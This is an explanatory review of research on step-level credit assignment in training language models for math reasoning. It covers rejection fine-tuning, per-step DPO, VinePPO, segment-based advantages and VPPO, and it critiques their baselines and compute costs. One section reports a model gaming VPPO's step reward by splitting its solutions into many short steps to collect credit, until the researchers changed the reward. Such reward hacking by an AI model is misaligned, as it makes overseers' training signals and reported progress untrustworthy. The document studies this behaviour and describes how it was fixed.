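The RFT runs isolate the effect of self-generated text. Even with one correct trace per problem, which made the two training sets the same size, RFT beat SFT by more than one point. Setlur and colleagues think the self-generated traces are easier to learn because the base model already assigns them a higher probability than solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini.

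One experiment on MATH tested whether wrong traces help by themselves. Standard DPO with correct and wrong traces paired arbitrarily did not beat SFT, and adding more problems made it worse. A pairing rule from earlier work, which matches correct and wrong traces whose wording differs as much as possible, helped somewhat but still did worse than per-step DPO.

The second comparison is the most informative because, according to the appendix, per-step DPO uses the same pairing rule. The main remaining difference is that per-step DPO cuts the wrong trace at the failing step. But cutting also shortens the rejected text, which could help wherever the cut falls. As with Self-Explore, there was no control run with random steps.

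Another experiment used the step scores without penalising any steps. The team scored the steps of correct and wrong traces, discarded the half of the traces with the lowest minimum step scores, and trained the model to imitate the rest. On 8,000 problems, this filtered RFT beat ordinary RFT on both benchmarks but did worse than per-step DPO. The step scores evidently help even with imitation alone, and the comparison with DPO suggests that penalising bad steps helps further.

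Setlur and colleagues also tested the full Algorithm 1 on MATH. Part 2 of the algorithm looks for *spurious steps*, which are irrelevant or wrong steps in traces that still reach the correct answer. It samples continuations from each step of a correct trace, finds the first step with a low value, and adds the trace up to that step as another rejected text. This lowered the error at every data size.

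They attribute the gain to better coverage and more accurate advantages. But Part 2 also adds training pairs and needs more rollouts, and no run gave Part 1 the same extra budget. The pseudocode picks the lowest-valued step of every correct trace, which would penalise a step even in a flawless solution. According to the text, however, the experiment used a relative threshold, so it could leave flawless solutions unpenalised.

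### Fewer problems, more computation

The eightfold figure refers to the number of problems obtained from GPT-4 and Gemini, not the number of training examples. With eight scored traces per problem, 16,000 problems yield up to 128,000 preference pairs, which matches the number of solutions in the largest SFT set.

It also leaves out computation. For traces of six steps, scoring one problem takes 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 continuations. Continuations from later steps are short, so all 240 together contain about as much text as 100 complete traces. RFT already samples 100 traces per problem, so step scoring roughly doubles the amount of sampling. MATH solutions are often longer. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) cites an average of about eight steps, which would require 320 continuations, or as much text as 140 complete traces. SFT needs no sampling from the model.

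Setlur and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on clusters of eight H100 GPUs, or about 8,000 GPU-hours, and $3,000 in GPT-4 credits. They don't say how much of the GPU time went into step scoring. The GPU time would cost less than the credits only if an H100 rented for under 40 cents an hour, which is far below the usual price. In this experiment, buying more problems may well have been cheaper than getting more out of each one.

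Saving training data matters more when new problems are hard to find. Kazemnejad and colleagues care how much a model learns from each problem because difficult problems with checkable answers are scarce. In 2024, GPT-4 could cheaply write variations on grade-school questions, but it couldn't supply reliable solutions to problems beyond its ability. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic solutions to harder problems may contain errors.

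One of their experiments suggests that using the same computation to sample more correct traces wouldn't achieve as much. They fixed the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct traces from 10,000 to 50,000. The best result matched SFT on twice as many problems. With more traces than that, the error levelled off, and on GSM8K it rose. Ordinary RFT therefore seems to improve data efficiency over SFT by at most a factor of about two, however many traces it gets. The filtered version might go further, but they tested it only on 8,000 problems.

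Online reinforcement learning is harder to beat because it samples new traces from the model throughout training, so the wrong traces always reflect the model's current mistakes. Per-step DPO instead takes all its wrong traces from the SFT policy before training begins. The scaling study has no online baseline with outcome rewards. One would have been feasible, because RFT sampling and step scoring together used about 200 traces per problem, three times the 64 that Kazemnejad and colleagues used for a complete online training run.

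Those 64 traces come from a comparison that is closer to equal computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-7B and a smaller model, RhoMath-1.1B, on MATH and GSM8K. All methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on 64 traces per question. The methods without step-level credit included GRPO, iterated rejection fine-tuning and a variant of DPO. VinePPO, their own method, also sampled rollouts from intermediate steps to estimate step advantages. These rollouts didn't count towards the 64 traces, but they generally made each training iteration slower.

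VinePPO still reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, which is good evidence that step-level credit can save more time than its rollouts take. But that threefold saving is the best case, and it is in training time, so it neither confirms nor contradicts an eightfold saving in training problems.

The rollouts may also need less compute. *Segment Policy Optimization* estimates advantages for longer stretches of text. On MATH with DeepSeekMath-7B, its method performed about as well as VinePPO while sampling from far fewer points. Accuracy continued to improve when the stretches became shorter partway through training, so some of the finer detail was useful.

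### Were the baselines as well tuned?

The result for standard DPO deserves some suspicion, since other researchers have used whole-trace pairs successfully. Setlur and colleagues tuned β and report that they couldn't fully avoid the loss of accuracy, but they don't describe a search over learning rates for standard DPO.

*Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) shows how much both β and the learning rate matter. DPO on whole traces from a stronger model reached its highest accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with β at 0.001, a hundredth of the value that Setlur and colleagues used for per-step DPO on MATH. The run peaked at about 80.9% and then collapsed. A different learning rate with the same β gave a peak of about 82.3%. The data and models differ too much to carry these settings over, but the results show that a search over β alone can miss the best DPO run.

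The choice of pairs also matters. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) tested three families of 1.5-billion-parameter models. DPO with randomly chosen wrong traces slightly lowered accuracy on MATH in some cases, which agrees with the scaling study. Accuracy rose on both MATH and GSM8K when a verifier selected harder wrong traces and the pairs were weighted accordingly. Standard DPO may therefore fail partly because its pairs are uninformative, which better selection can fix without locating the failing step.

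Setlur and colleagues mention that random pairs often need an additional loss term to work well. Their comparison omits IRPO (iterative reasoning preference optimization), which adds such a term by also training the model directly on the correct trace of each pair. Comparing per-step DPO with IRPO, with a full search over settings for both, would give a fairer estimate of what the failing step contributes.

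### Comparisons since 2024

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the eightfold figure. When Setlur and colleagues submitted their paper, they hadn't released their code or synthetic data, though they planned to. Later papers mostly compare methods at a single data size, so they show the difference in performance but not how many more training problems the weaker method would need to match the stronger one.

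At a single dataset size, the advantage of step-level pairs has often been small. In *MDPO* (2025), Qwen2-7B-Instruct starts at 54.2% on MATH and reaches 54.6% with standard DPO and 55.1% with Step-DPO. The half-point difference could be due to chance. But if error falls with training data $D$ as slowly as $D^{-0.05}$, standard DPO would need about 1.25 times the data to match it.

*Full-Step-DPO* evaluates the Step-DPO models that Lai and colleagues released. Compared with the four models they started from, their accuracy changed by +0.7, −0.8, +1.2 and +1.0 points on MATH and rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points on GSM8K. The paper's own method, which uses scores for all steps, did better in every case.

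In *Step-KTO* (2025), after one round of training an 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome-level method IRPO scored 58.2% on MATH-500 and Step-DPO scored 56.8%. KTO, which learns from unpaired good and bad traces, scored 56.2%, and Step-KTO, which adds judgements of individual steps to KTO, scored 59.4%. With 500 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so none of these differences is reliable. The results still show that a good outcome-level baseline can perform about as well as Step-DPO.

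These results don't refute the scaling study. Step-DPO contrasts one wrong step with one correct step, whereas Setlur and colleagues used complete correct traces. In the Self-Explore experiments, the single-step design kept only a fraction of the gain. MDPO started from an extensively trained model, which may have less to gain from a few thousand pairs.

The table collects the scores from comparisons that include an outcome-level method. The last row comes from reinforcement learning.

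| Study | Model and test | Outcome-level training | Step-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MDPO* | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, MATH | DPO 54.6 | Step-DPO 55.1 |
| *Step-KTO* | 8B model, MATH-500 | IRPO 58.2, KTO 56.2 | Step-DPO 56.8, Step-KTO 59.4 |
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | final-answer reward 53.75 | step rewards 63.73 |

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report the largest difference. They trained a half-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with five traces per problem and the same number of updates for each reward type. The model scored almost ten points higher when they rewarded steps than when they rewarded the final answer, and the step rewards used no rollouts from intermediate steps.

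However, their step reward is the share of steps whose result matches a calculation in the reference solution. This gives the model information that the answer check doesn't provide, but the whole trace still receives a single reward, which doesn't identify the failing step. The result shows the value of comparing against worked solutions, not of finding errors with the model's own rollouts.

The quality of the reasoning didn't improve along with the accuracy. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the traces from the model trained with step rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained with final-answer rewards. Combining the two rewards, with a weight of 10% on the step reward, gave an accuracy of 49.3%, lower than with either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflict, but variation between training runs could also explain the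 drop.

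## How per-step negatives weaken spurious correlations

Palandye and colleagues found that accuracy can rise without better reasoning. This can happen because a trace can contain bad steps and still end in the right answer, and training on it teaches the model those steps too. Setlur and colleagues argue that per-step negatives undo some of this damage, and offer this as an explanation for the data savings.

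### How imitation picks up a spurious step

One of their examples is about a girl called Betty, who wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The SFT policy's solution, in slightly shortened form, was:

1. Her grandparents gave her 2 × 15 = 30 dollars.
2. In total, she received 30 + 15 = 45 dollars.
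3. **The total amount she needs is 100 × 2 = 200 dollars.** (spurious)
4. She needs 100 / 2 = 50 dollars in total.
5. She still needs to save 50 − 45 = 5 dollars.

The answer is right, so the trace passes the answer check and goes into the RFT data. Setlur and colleagues estimated the advantage of each step in traces like this one and found that the steps with the lowest advantage were wrong or irrelevant. Here only step 3 is like that, since doubling the price makes no sense and no later step uses the 200.

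RFT raises the probability of each step given all the text before it, so the model learns to write step 4 in a context that includes step 3. The trace doesn't show whether step 4 follows from the problem or from step 3. If the model ties step 4 to step 3, it may learn to double the price first, and that habit can lead to a wrong answer on a new problem. In imitation learning, this is called *causal confusion*, where the learner copies the right actions but ties them to the wrong cause. For example, a driving system trained on recordings of human drivers might learn to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is on, because the two always occur together.

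Sampling more correct traces doesn't help, because traces with the same kinds of bad steps keep passing the answer check. Setlur and colleagues use this to explain why RFT stopped improving, and got worse on GSM8K, when they kept adding correct traces for the same problems.

Some of their other examples contain worse errors than a stray line. In a problem about pizza ingredients, the model claims that a cup holds 16 teaspoons and divides 128 by 16, which happens to give the right amount of salt. In another, the task is to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 1AB3. The trace answers 16 and is marked correct, although the right answer is 13 because leading zeros don't count. Either the reference answer or the answer check must have been wrong. Rollouts can't fix an error like this, since they would score every step towards 13 as a mistake.

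### Planting spurious steps on purpose

Setlur and colleagues tested whether spurious steps do harm by adding more of them. They searched the SFT policy's wrong traces for steps from which most rollouts failed, and inserted these steps at random places in the correct traces used for RFT. In one resulting trace, the model counts 16 marbles, adds 12 to get 28, and then continues from 16 instead of 28. All the traces still ended in the right answer.

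RFT on these traces produced a model that was less accurate than the SFT policy and often wrote such steps itself. Per-step DPO on data generated by this model then raised accuracy by more than 6 points.

The drop is good evidence that spurious steps do harm, because RFT on ordinary traces beats SFT. The size of the drop is less informative, since a line inserted at random disrupts a solution more than most spurious steps a model writes on its own.

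The recovery is harder to interpret because per-step DPO also helps models without planted steps. On the scaling curves in the previous section, it matches RFT trained on about four times as much data, a gain of roughly four or five points at those error levels. Unlearning the planted steps may therefore account for only a couple of the six points recovered. Running standard DPO on the damaged model would have shown whether the recovery depends on step-level pairs.

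Setlur and colleagues also plotted the average continuation value after each of the first eight steps for the SFT policy and three DPO variants. Only per-step DPO had higher values than SFT at every step. Standard DPO had a poor success rate at the early steps, which the team considers critical, and improved only on steps they call irrelevant.

If the averages in this plot come from each model's own traces, the per-step DPO curve mostly reflects that model's higher accuracy. When a model continues its own traces, the average value after a step equals the average value before it, because the earlier value is already an average over the possible next steps. A more accurate model would therefore be ahead at every step, apart from changes that occur as shorter traces end.

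### Why a spurious step gets a low advantage

SFT minimises an average loss, so a model can have a low loss and still have learned a few steps badly. Setlur and colleagues assume that these include some spurious steps. They propose that when the model samples continuations from such a step, it often fails to get back to the solution it saw in training. For example, after writing that Betty needs 200 dollars, it may subtract 45 and answer 155. These failures lower the continuation value, so the spurious step gets a low advantage.

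By Theorem 6.1, per-step DPO on ideal pairs is equivalent to weighting each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. The table shows these weights for the wallet solution, using invented continuation values and β = 0.3.

| Prefix ends with | Continuation value | Step advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the problem | 0.60 | – | – |
| step 1 (30 dollars) | 0.65 | +0.05 | 1.2 |
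| step 2 (45 dollars) | 0.75 | +0.10 | 1.4 |
| step 3 (200 dollars) | 0.35 | −0.40 | 0.3 |
| step 4 (50 dollars) | 0.90 | +0.55 | 6.3 |
| step 5 (5 dollars) | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.4 |

RFT would give all five steps a weight of 1. Advantage weighting gives step 3, the spurious step, a weight of about a quarter and step 4 a weight of six. But the model learns step 4 in a context that includes step 3, so it also gets better at recovering from the spurious step. That raises the value after step 3 and makes the spurious step harder to detect next time.

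This explanation also doesn't fully match the version of per-step DPO used in most of the experiments, which looks for failing steps only in wrong traces. The wallet solution is correct, so that version can discourage the doubling only if the same doubling also appears in a wrong trace, such as one that ends in 155. The first pit there could be the line with 200 or the subtraction after it, but Algorithm 1 would include the line with 200 in the rejected text either way. Part 2 of the algorithm, which searches correct traces, addresses the problem more directly.

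The explanation holds only if the model has learned the spurious step imperfectly. If it has memorised the whole wallet solution, it will reproduce steps 4 and 5 after step 3 and reach the right answer every time, so step 3 will look harmless.

### The comparison with robust optimization

Setlur and colleagues also compare advantage weighting with *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data, so a model can do well overall and still fail on a small part of it. DRO instead minimises the loss under the worst of several possible data distributions. In a version called Group DRO, each distribution is a group of examples, and the objective is

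$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim g}\left[\ell_\theta(z)\right]$$

where $\ell_\theta(z)$ is the loss on example $z$ and $g$ ranges over the groups. In practice, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

In the comparison, critical steps correspond to the neglected group. Suppose a model writes 19 steps of a 20-step trace with 99% probability each and the one critical step with 22% probability. The average loss is the same as if it wrote every step with about 92% probability, so the average doesn't show that a single step causes most of the failures. Weighting by advantage concentrates training on that step.

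The comparison between Group DRO and advantage weighting fails for spurious steps, because Group DRO gives more weight to what has a high loss, while advantage weighting weights steps by their effect on success. A badly learned spurious step has a high loss and a low advantage, so Group DRO would train the model harder on a step it should unlearn.

The paper presents the link to DRO as an intuitive explanation and doesn't prove it. What the team does prove, besides Theorem 6.1, is a lower bound on how much advantage-weighted reinforcement learning improves the success rate $J$ over the SFT policy. In simplified notation, the proof gives

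$$J(\pi_{\text{neg}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sft}}) \;\gtrsim\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log Z_j\Big] - \text{overestimation} - \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{D}}$$

$$Z_j = \sum_a \pi_{\text{sft}}(a \mid s_j)\, \exp\big(A(s_j,a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{neg}}$ is the trained policy, $s_j$ is the prefix before a step, $a$ ranges over the possible next steps, $D$ is the number of training problems and $c_0$ is a constant. The overestimation term measures how far the estimated advantages exceed the true ones. (The theorem as printed has a plus sign before the last term, but the proof leads to a minus, which also makes more sense because a guarantee should be weaker with fewer problems.)

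If the choice of step makes no difference, every advantage is 0 and $Z_j$ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and adds nothing to the guaranteed gain. The guaranteed gain grows as the advantages spread out. In the earlier baker example, the model wrote "18 bags" or "16 bags" with equal probability, and the advantages were +0.40 and −0.40. With β = 0.3, $Z$ is about 2.03, so the guaranteed gain from the first term is 0.21. The ideal policy would gain about 0.35.

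The theorem supports the claim that some steps matter more than others and that training can exploit this, but it doesn't cover causal confusion. The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prefix, so what the model learns at one prefix doesn't affect any other. Spurious correlations do harm because what a neural network learns on one problem affects its output on others.

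### The star-graph experiment

Setlur and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small task where they knew the critical step in advance. The model gets a list of links between numbered nodes, in random order, and has to write the path from the centre to a given end. For example, one graph has two arms:

- 8 → 3 → 10 → 1
- 8 → 17 → 14 → 13

When asked for the path from 8 to 13, the model should write 8, 17, 14, 13. The 17 is the hard part because the model can only work it out by tracing the path backwards from 13. After that, it just has to look up which node follows 17 and which follows 14.

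During SFT, the model is always given the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learns to look up the next one. Most of the remaining loss comes from the first node after the centre. The model gradually memorises the right node for each of the 30,000 training graphs instead of learning to trace backwards, and this memorisation doesn't help on new graphs. A model that picks an arm at random and follows it to the end would get half of the new graphs right.

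The team fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and started per-step DPO from three points in the SFT run: iteration 60, when the model was under-trained; iteration 200, when its loss on held-out graphs was lowest; and iteration 580, when it was over-trained. Before every update, they sampled five rollouts per step from the current model to estimate advantages.

When per-step DPO started from the SFT checkpoints at iterations 60 and 200, the training loss fell quickly and the error on new graphs dropped sharply. Continued SFT hardly changed the test error. When started from the iteration 580 checkpoint, per-step DPO had the same test error as SFT.

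Step advantages explain the difference. A model that guesses which arm to take has a value of 0.5 at the start. If it can already follow an arm, the value rises to about 1 after the right node and falls to 0 after the wrong one. The resulting advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 distinguish this node from the others, where the value barely changes. An over-trained model might pick the right node on 98% of its training graphs, so the right node's advantage is only +0.02 and the wrong node rarely appears in a sample. In the experiment, the hard node already had a high value by iteration 500.

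The experiment doesn't show why the model learned to trace backwards. SFT already shows the model which node is right, so per-step DPO adds no new answers. The gain could come from the contrast with the wrong arm or from concentrating the training on one node. An SFT run with extra weight on the first node would help distinguish between these explanations.

Setlur and colleagues generated their RFT data for the mathematics problems with an SFT policy trained for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of the usual five. The star-graph results suggest that stopping early also makes step advantages more informative, because the model has less time to memorise the training solutions.

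### When training reinforces a spurious step

The same mechanism can work in reverse and reinforce a spurious step. Suppose the model writes such a step on a training problem and still reaches the right answer in most rollouts. The estimated advantage is then too high, and training makes the step more likely. More of the next rollouts contain it, so the model gets more training on reaching the right answer after it, and the estimate rises again. Setlur and colleagues describe this as a downward spiral in which advantage-weighted training would only increase the model's dependence on the step. The overestimation term in their bound represents this effect.

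They address this by using best-of-5 values, which they expect to have lower variance. But more precise estimates help only if the error is random. If the model has memorised how to get from the spurious step to the answer on a training problem, its success rate from that step really is high. The step does harm on other problems, and rollouts on the training problem don't measure that harm.

A larger $K$ can even hide spurious steps. In the wallet table, the value falls from 0.75 to 0.35 at step 3, a drop of 0.40. Under the best-of-5 policy, it falls from 0.999 to 0.884, a drop of about 0.12. According to an appendix to the paper, when $K$ is large, a single successful rollout can give a spurious step a high value, and the method may even label the step as critical.

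Trained step scorers have a similar weakness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, which it calls overcredit bias. It attributes this partly to the training data, where correct steps can outnumber wrong ones because even a wrong trace often has many correct steps before its first decisive error. This imbalance biases the scorer towards high scores. Replacing rollouts with a PRM may therefore remove the sampling noise but still give spurious steps too much credit.

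### Right answers from invalid reasoning in newer models

Spurious reasoning is still common in models released after these experiments. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26% of the correct responses.

Outcome rewards do push against this to some extent. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume that valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$ and invalid reasoning with a lower probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the traces is valid, the average GRPO advantage in a large group is

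$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Valid reasoning gets a positive advantage on average, although the answer check never looks at it. The pressure depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$, as two invented problems show.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with valid reasoning | 30% | 60% |
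| Right answer after valid reasoning | 90% | 98% |
| Right answer after invalid reasoning | 20% | 90% |
| Average advantage of valid reasoning | +1.00 | +0.14 |
| Average advantage of invalid reasoning | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Correct answers with invalid reasoning | 34% | 38% |

On the easy problem, the model nearly always gets the answer right whether or not its reasoning is valid, so outcome rewards do little to improve its reasoning. About 43% of groups of 16 traces would also be entirely correct, and these groups give no signal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning may not be the most reliable way to reach the answer. If a spurious shortcut is more reliable, outcome rewards strengthen the shortcut.

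They trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a recipe based on GRPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose slowly from the first training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

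They also compared a published DAPO model with its base model, counting an attempt as successful only if both the answer and reasoning were correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model stayed ahead even when each model got 1,024 attempts per problem. It was less clearly ahead on the easier MATH-500 and showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Because the judge model can make mistakes, the team had it check each solution several times and reviewed some verdicts by hand.

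Step-level signals could help train a model where outcome rewards provide little or no signal. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) rewards the correct thoughts in a correct solution and penalises the incorrect ones. The size of the reward is proportional to the share of correct solutions in the group, so it is largest when every solution is correct and GRPO gives no signal.

Filtering is a simpler option. *Beyond Correctness* uses a PRM to rank the correct responses and drops the lower half, which removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. This lowers the share of flawed responses from 26% to about 18%, but it also discards about 44% of the sound ones. A PRM may not be the best tool for this. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three ways to detect correct answers with flawed reasoning,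 and favours a model that grades solutions against a rubric over both a PRM and a yes-or-no verifier.

The evidence that per-step DPO improves reasoning is indirect. Setlur and colleagues report accuracy and step values, but not how many correct answers came from valid reasoning before and after training.

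## Step-level penalties during reinforcement learning

Unlike per-step DPO, online reinforcement learning samples new traces after every update, often for hundreds of rounds. The step advantages change along with the model.

In the earlier baker example, the value after step 2 was 0.45 because the model wrote "18 bags" (value 0.85) and "16 bags" (value 0.05) equally often. Once training raises the probability of "18 bags" to 90%, the value after step 2 becomes 0.77. The advantage of "18 bags" then falls from +0.40 to +0.08, and that of "16 bags" falls from −0.40 to −0.72. Stored advantages would be too high for "18 bags" and not negative enough for "16 bags", so a method that relies on rollouts needs new rollouts at every update.

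### VinePPO

PPO trains a value network alongside the model to track these changes. Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces that network with rollouts. It seems to have been the first method to base every update of a reinforcement learning run on step advantages measured with rollouts. Each update uses 512 traces, eight for each of 64 problems. The current model generates nine rollouts from every step boundary, and every token of a step gets that step's advantage. The model uses the rollouts only to estimate values and doesn't train on them.

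For a trace of eight steps, the rollouts contain about as much text as 40 complete traces. The slowdown is much smaller than that because generating text is fast compared with training on it, and because VinePPO has no value network to train.

| | RhoMath-1.1B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Updates VinePPO needs to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
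| Time VinePPO needs to match it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 divided by a slowdown of 1.87 is 1.5. Those for the smaller model are less consistent. Each update takes 4.75 times as long, so nine times fewer updates should cut training time by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.0.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also looked at why PPO did worse. By the usual measure of fit, its value network was well trained. But when they gave it five possible next steps, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of the training run. Its errors also grew towards the end of a trace, where the text looks less like the training data. This may help explain why GRPO can perform well without a value network.

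VinePPO's estimates, each from nine rollouts, came within 0.05 of a reference value from 256 rollouts for 70% to 90% of prefixes. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of 1/9, so the estimate for a prefix with a true value of 0.5 is always off by at least 0.056. The overall accuracy is possible only because most prefixes have values near 0 or 1, where the rollouts nearly all agree. Estimates for values in between are still noisy. In one published example, two routine steps in adding a fraction get advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains an error or an insight.

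On RhoMath, VinePPO's accuracy rose as the number of rollouts per prefix increased from 1 to 3 to 9, and using more rollouts also saved time overall. Hwang and colleagues had found no benefit from increasing the number from 4 to 32 in Self-Explore. These ranges barely overlap, so both results could hold for both methods. The methods may still benefit differently from more rollouts, because Self-Explore uses the estimates only to choose which step to reject, whereas VinePPO multiplies every token's update by them, so any noise in the estimates directly affects training.

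### Cheaper rollouts for long traces

Sampling $K$ rollouts from each prefix of a trace of $n$ equal steps generates as much text as $K(n+1)/2$ complete traces. At $K = 9$, that is 40 traces for 8 steps and 454 for 100 steps. VinePPO limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the method would take a great deal of compute with a reasoning model that writes ten times as much.

*Segment Policy Optimization* reduces this computation by estimating advantages for segments, which need not match lines or sentences. For short solutions, its SPO-chain variant ends a segment after a fixed number of tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The value is most likely to change where the model was unsure what to write, so a boundary in the middle of a routine calculation would waste rollouts. The method can also apply the advantage only to the low-probability tokens in a segment.

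For long solutions, SPO-tree samples the traces as a tree. Suppose the model writes four openings, continues each in four ways, and finishes each of those in four ways. This produces 64 complete traces and 84 segments, but only as much text as 28 separate traces. SPO-tree estimates the value of each branching point from the traces that pass through it, and compares each segment with the others that start from the same text. SPO-chain would need about five times as much text to score 84 segments with four separate rollouts per boundary. However, all 64 traces in the tree start from only four openings, so they are less likely than 64 independent traces to include a rare opening idea that the model needs to solve the problem.

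In the reported results, SPO-chain beats PPO and GRPO by 6 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K, and SPO-tree beats GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH-500 when answers are limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. Limits that tight favour models that write shorter solutions, so part of SPO-tree's gain may come from brevity.

### Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization

Both methods learn from the model's own successes, so they get almost no signal from problems that it nearly always fails. Liu and colleagues get a signal for such problems from a process reward model. Their AIME 2025 pilot suggested that groups in which every attempt fails still contain useful steps. Continuing from good prefixes led to correct answers on 8 such questions, though with more attempts in total. On one other question, a full attempt succeeded but no continuation of a good prefix did.

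Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the PRM only to find the first error of a wrong trace. The PRM scores each step, and the first score below 0.8 marks the error. VPPO then gives each token $t$ of trace $i$ a return:

$$R_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trace is correct} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ lies in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

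In the simplest version, the rewarded prefix is the whole good prefix. The main experiments used α = 0.5. VPPO computes a token's advantage by averaging the returns within each trace, averaging those means over the group, and subtracting the result from the token's return. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

For example, a group might have one correct trace and three wrong ones, all of equal length, with a rewarded prefix covering 40% of each wrong trace's tokens. Each wrong trace then has an average return of 0.2, so the group mean is (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4. The table gives the advantages for this group and two others.

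| | 1 of 4 correct | 3 of 4 correct | 0 of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correct trace | +0.6 | +0.2 | – |
| Rewarded prefix of a wrong trace | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| The same with the never-negative rule | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Rest of a wrong trace | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| GRPO, correct trace | +0.75 | +0.25 | – |
| GRPO, wrong trace | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

When one of the four traces is correct, the good prefix of a wrong trace gets a small reward and the rest gets a larger penalty than in GRPO. On an easy problem, where three traces are correct, the group mean exceeds α, so even the good prefix gets a penalty. An optional rule replaces that penalty with 0. In this example, the rule changes the result when at least two of the four traces are correct.

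The last column shows what VPPO adds when every trace in a group fails. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, while VPPO encourages the good prefixes and discourages what follows them. VPPO still needs at least one trace with a good prefix. If every trace goes wrong in its first step, all advantages are 0, as they are under GRPO.

VPPO has the drawbacks of a validity rule. A valid step that leads to a dead end, such as deciding to find the roots of a quintic, still earns the reward. Unlike Self-Explore, VPPO also penalises everything after the first error, including steps that follow correctly from it. If a reasoning model corrects its mistake but the trace later fails for another reason, VPPO would penalise the correction too.

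### How the model exploited the reward

The first version of the reward also gave the model an incentive to write shorter steps. VPPO asks the model to number its steps and splits the trace at these numbers. If a long step contains an error near its end, the whole step counts as wrong, but if the model splits it into several small steps, it gets a reward for the sound ones. The number of steps in its solutions grew quickly during training. For one problem about composing two linear functions, the model used 26 steps, compared with 4 after Liu and colleagues changed the reward.

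Their fix is to leave the end of the good prefix unrewarded. They tried shortening the rewarded part by 200 tokens, by a tenth of the response's length, or by the length of the problem statement. The last option worked best, averaging 35.4% accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for the uncut prefix. They have no justification beyond this result for tying the cut to the length of the question, and on short solutions it can remove the whole reward. The baker problem's statement is longer than the two sound steps in its trace combined, so VPPO would penalise that entire trace, much as GRPO does.

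### Results

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition-level problems and compared VPPO with GRPO and two other ways of using a PRM. "Mixed" adds the average PRM score to the final reward. "RTS" gives a wrong trace a reward that grows with its share of sound steps. Both methods give the whole trace a single reward. The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

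| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Mixed | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| RTS | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO without the never-negative rule | **35.4** | **38.0** | 44.0 |
| VPPO with the rule | 34.7 | 37.2 | **44.8** |

In the headline comparison, the better VPPO variant scores 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation is the fairer baseline, because VPPO also omits that step. Against this baseline, the better variant gains 1.0 to 1.5 points and the other gains 0.2 to 0.7.

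For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the gain comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where VPPO scores 12.9% and GRPO without the standard deviation scores 6.7%. Without that benchmark, VPPO's lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3 points. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as these differences. The evidence for VPPO is therefore its lead on all three models rather than the size of any one gain.

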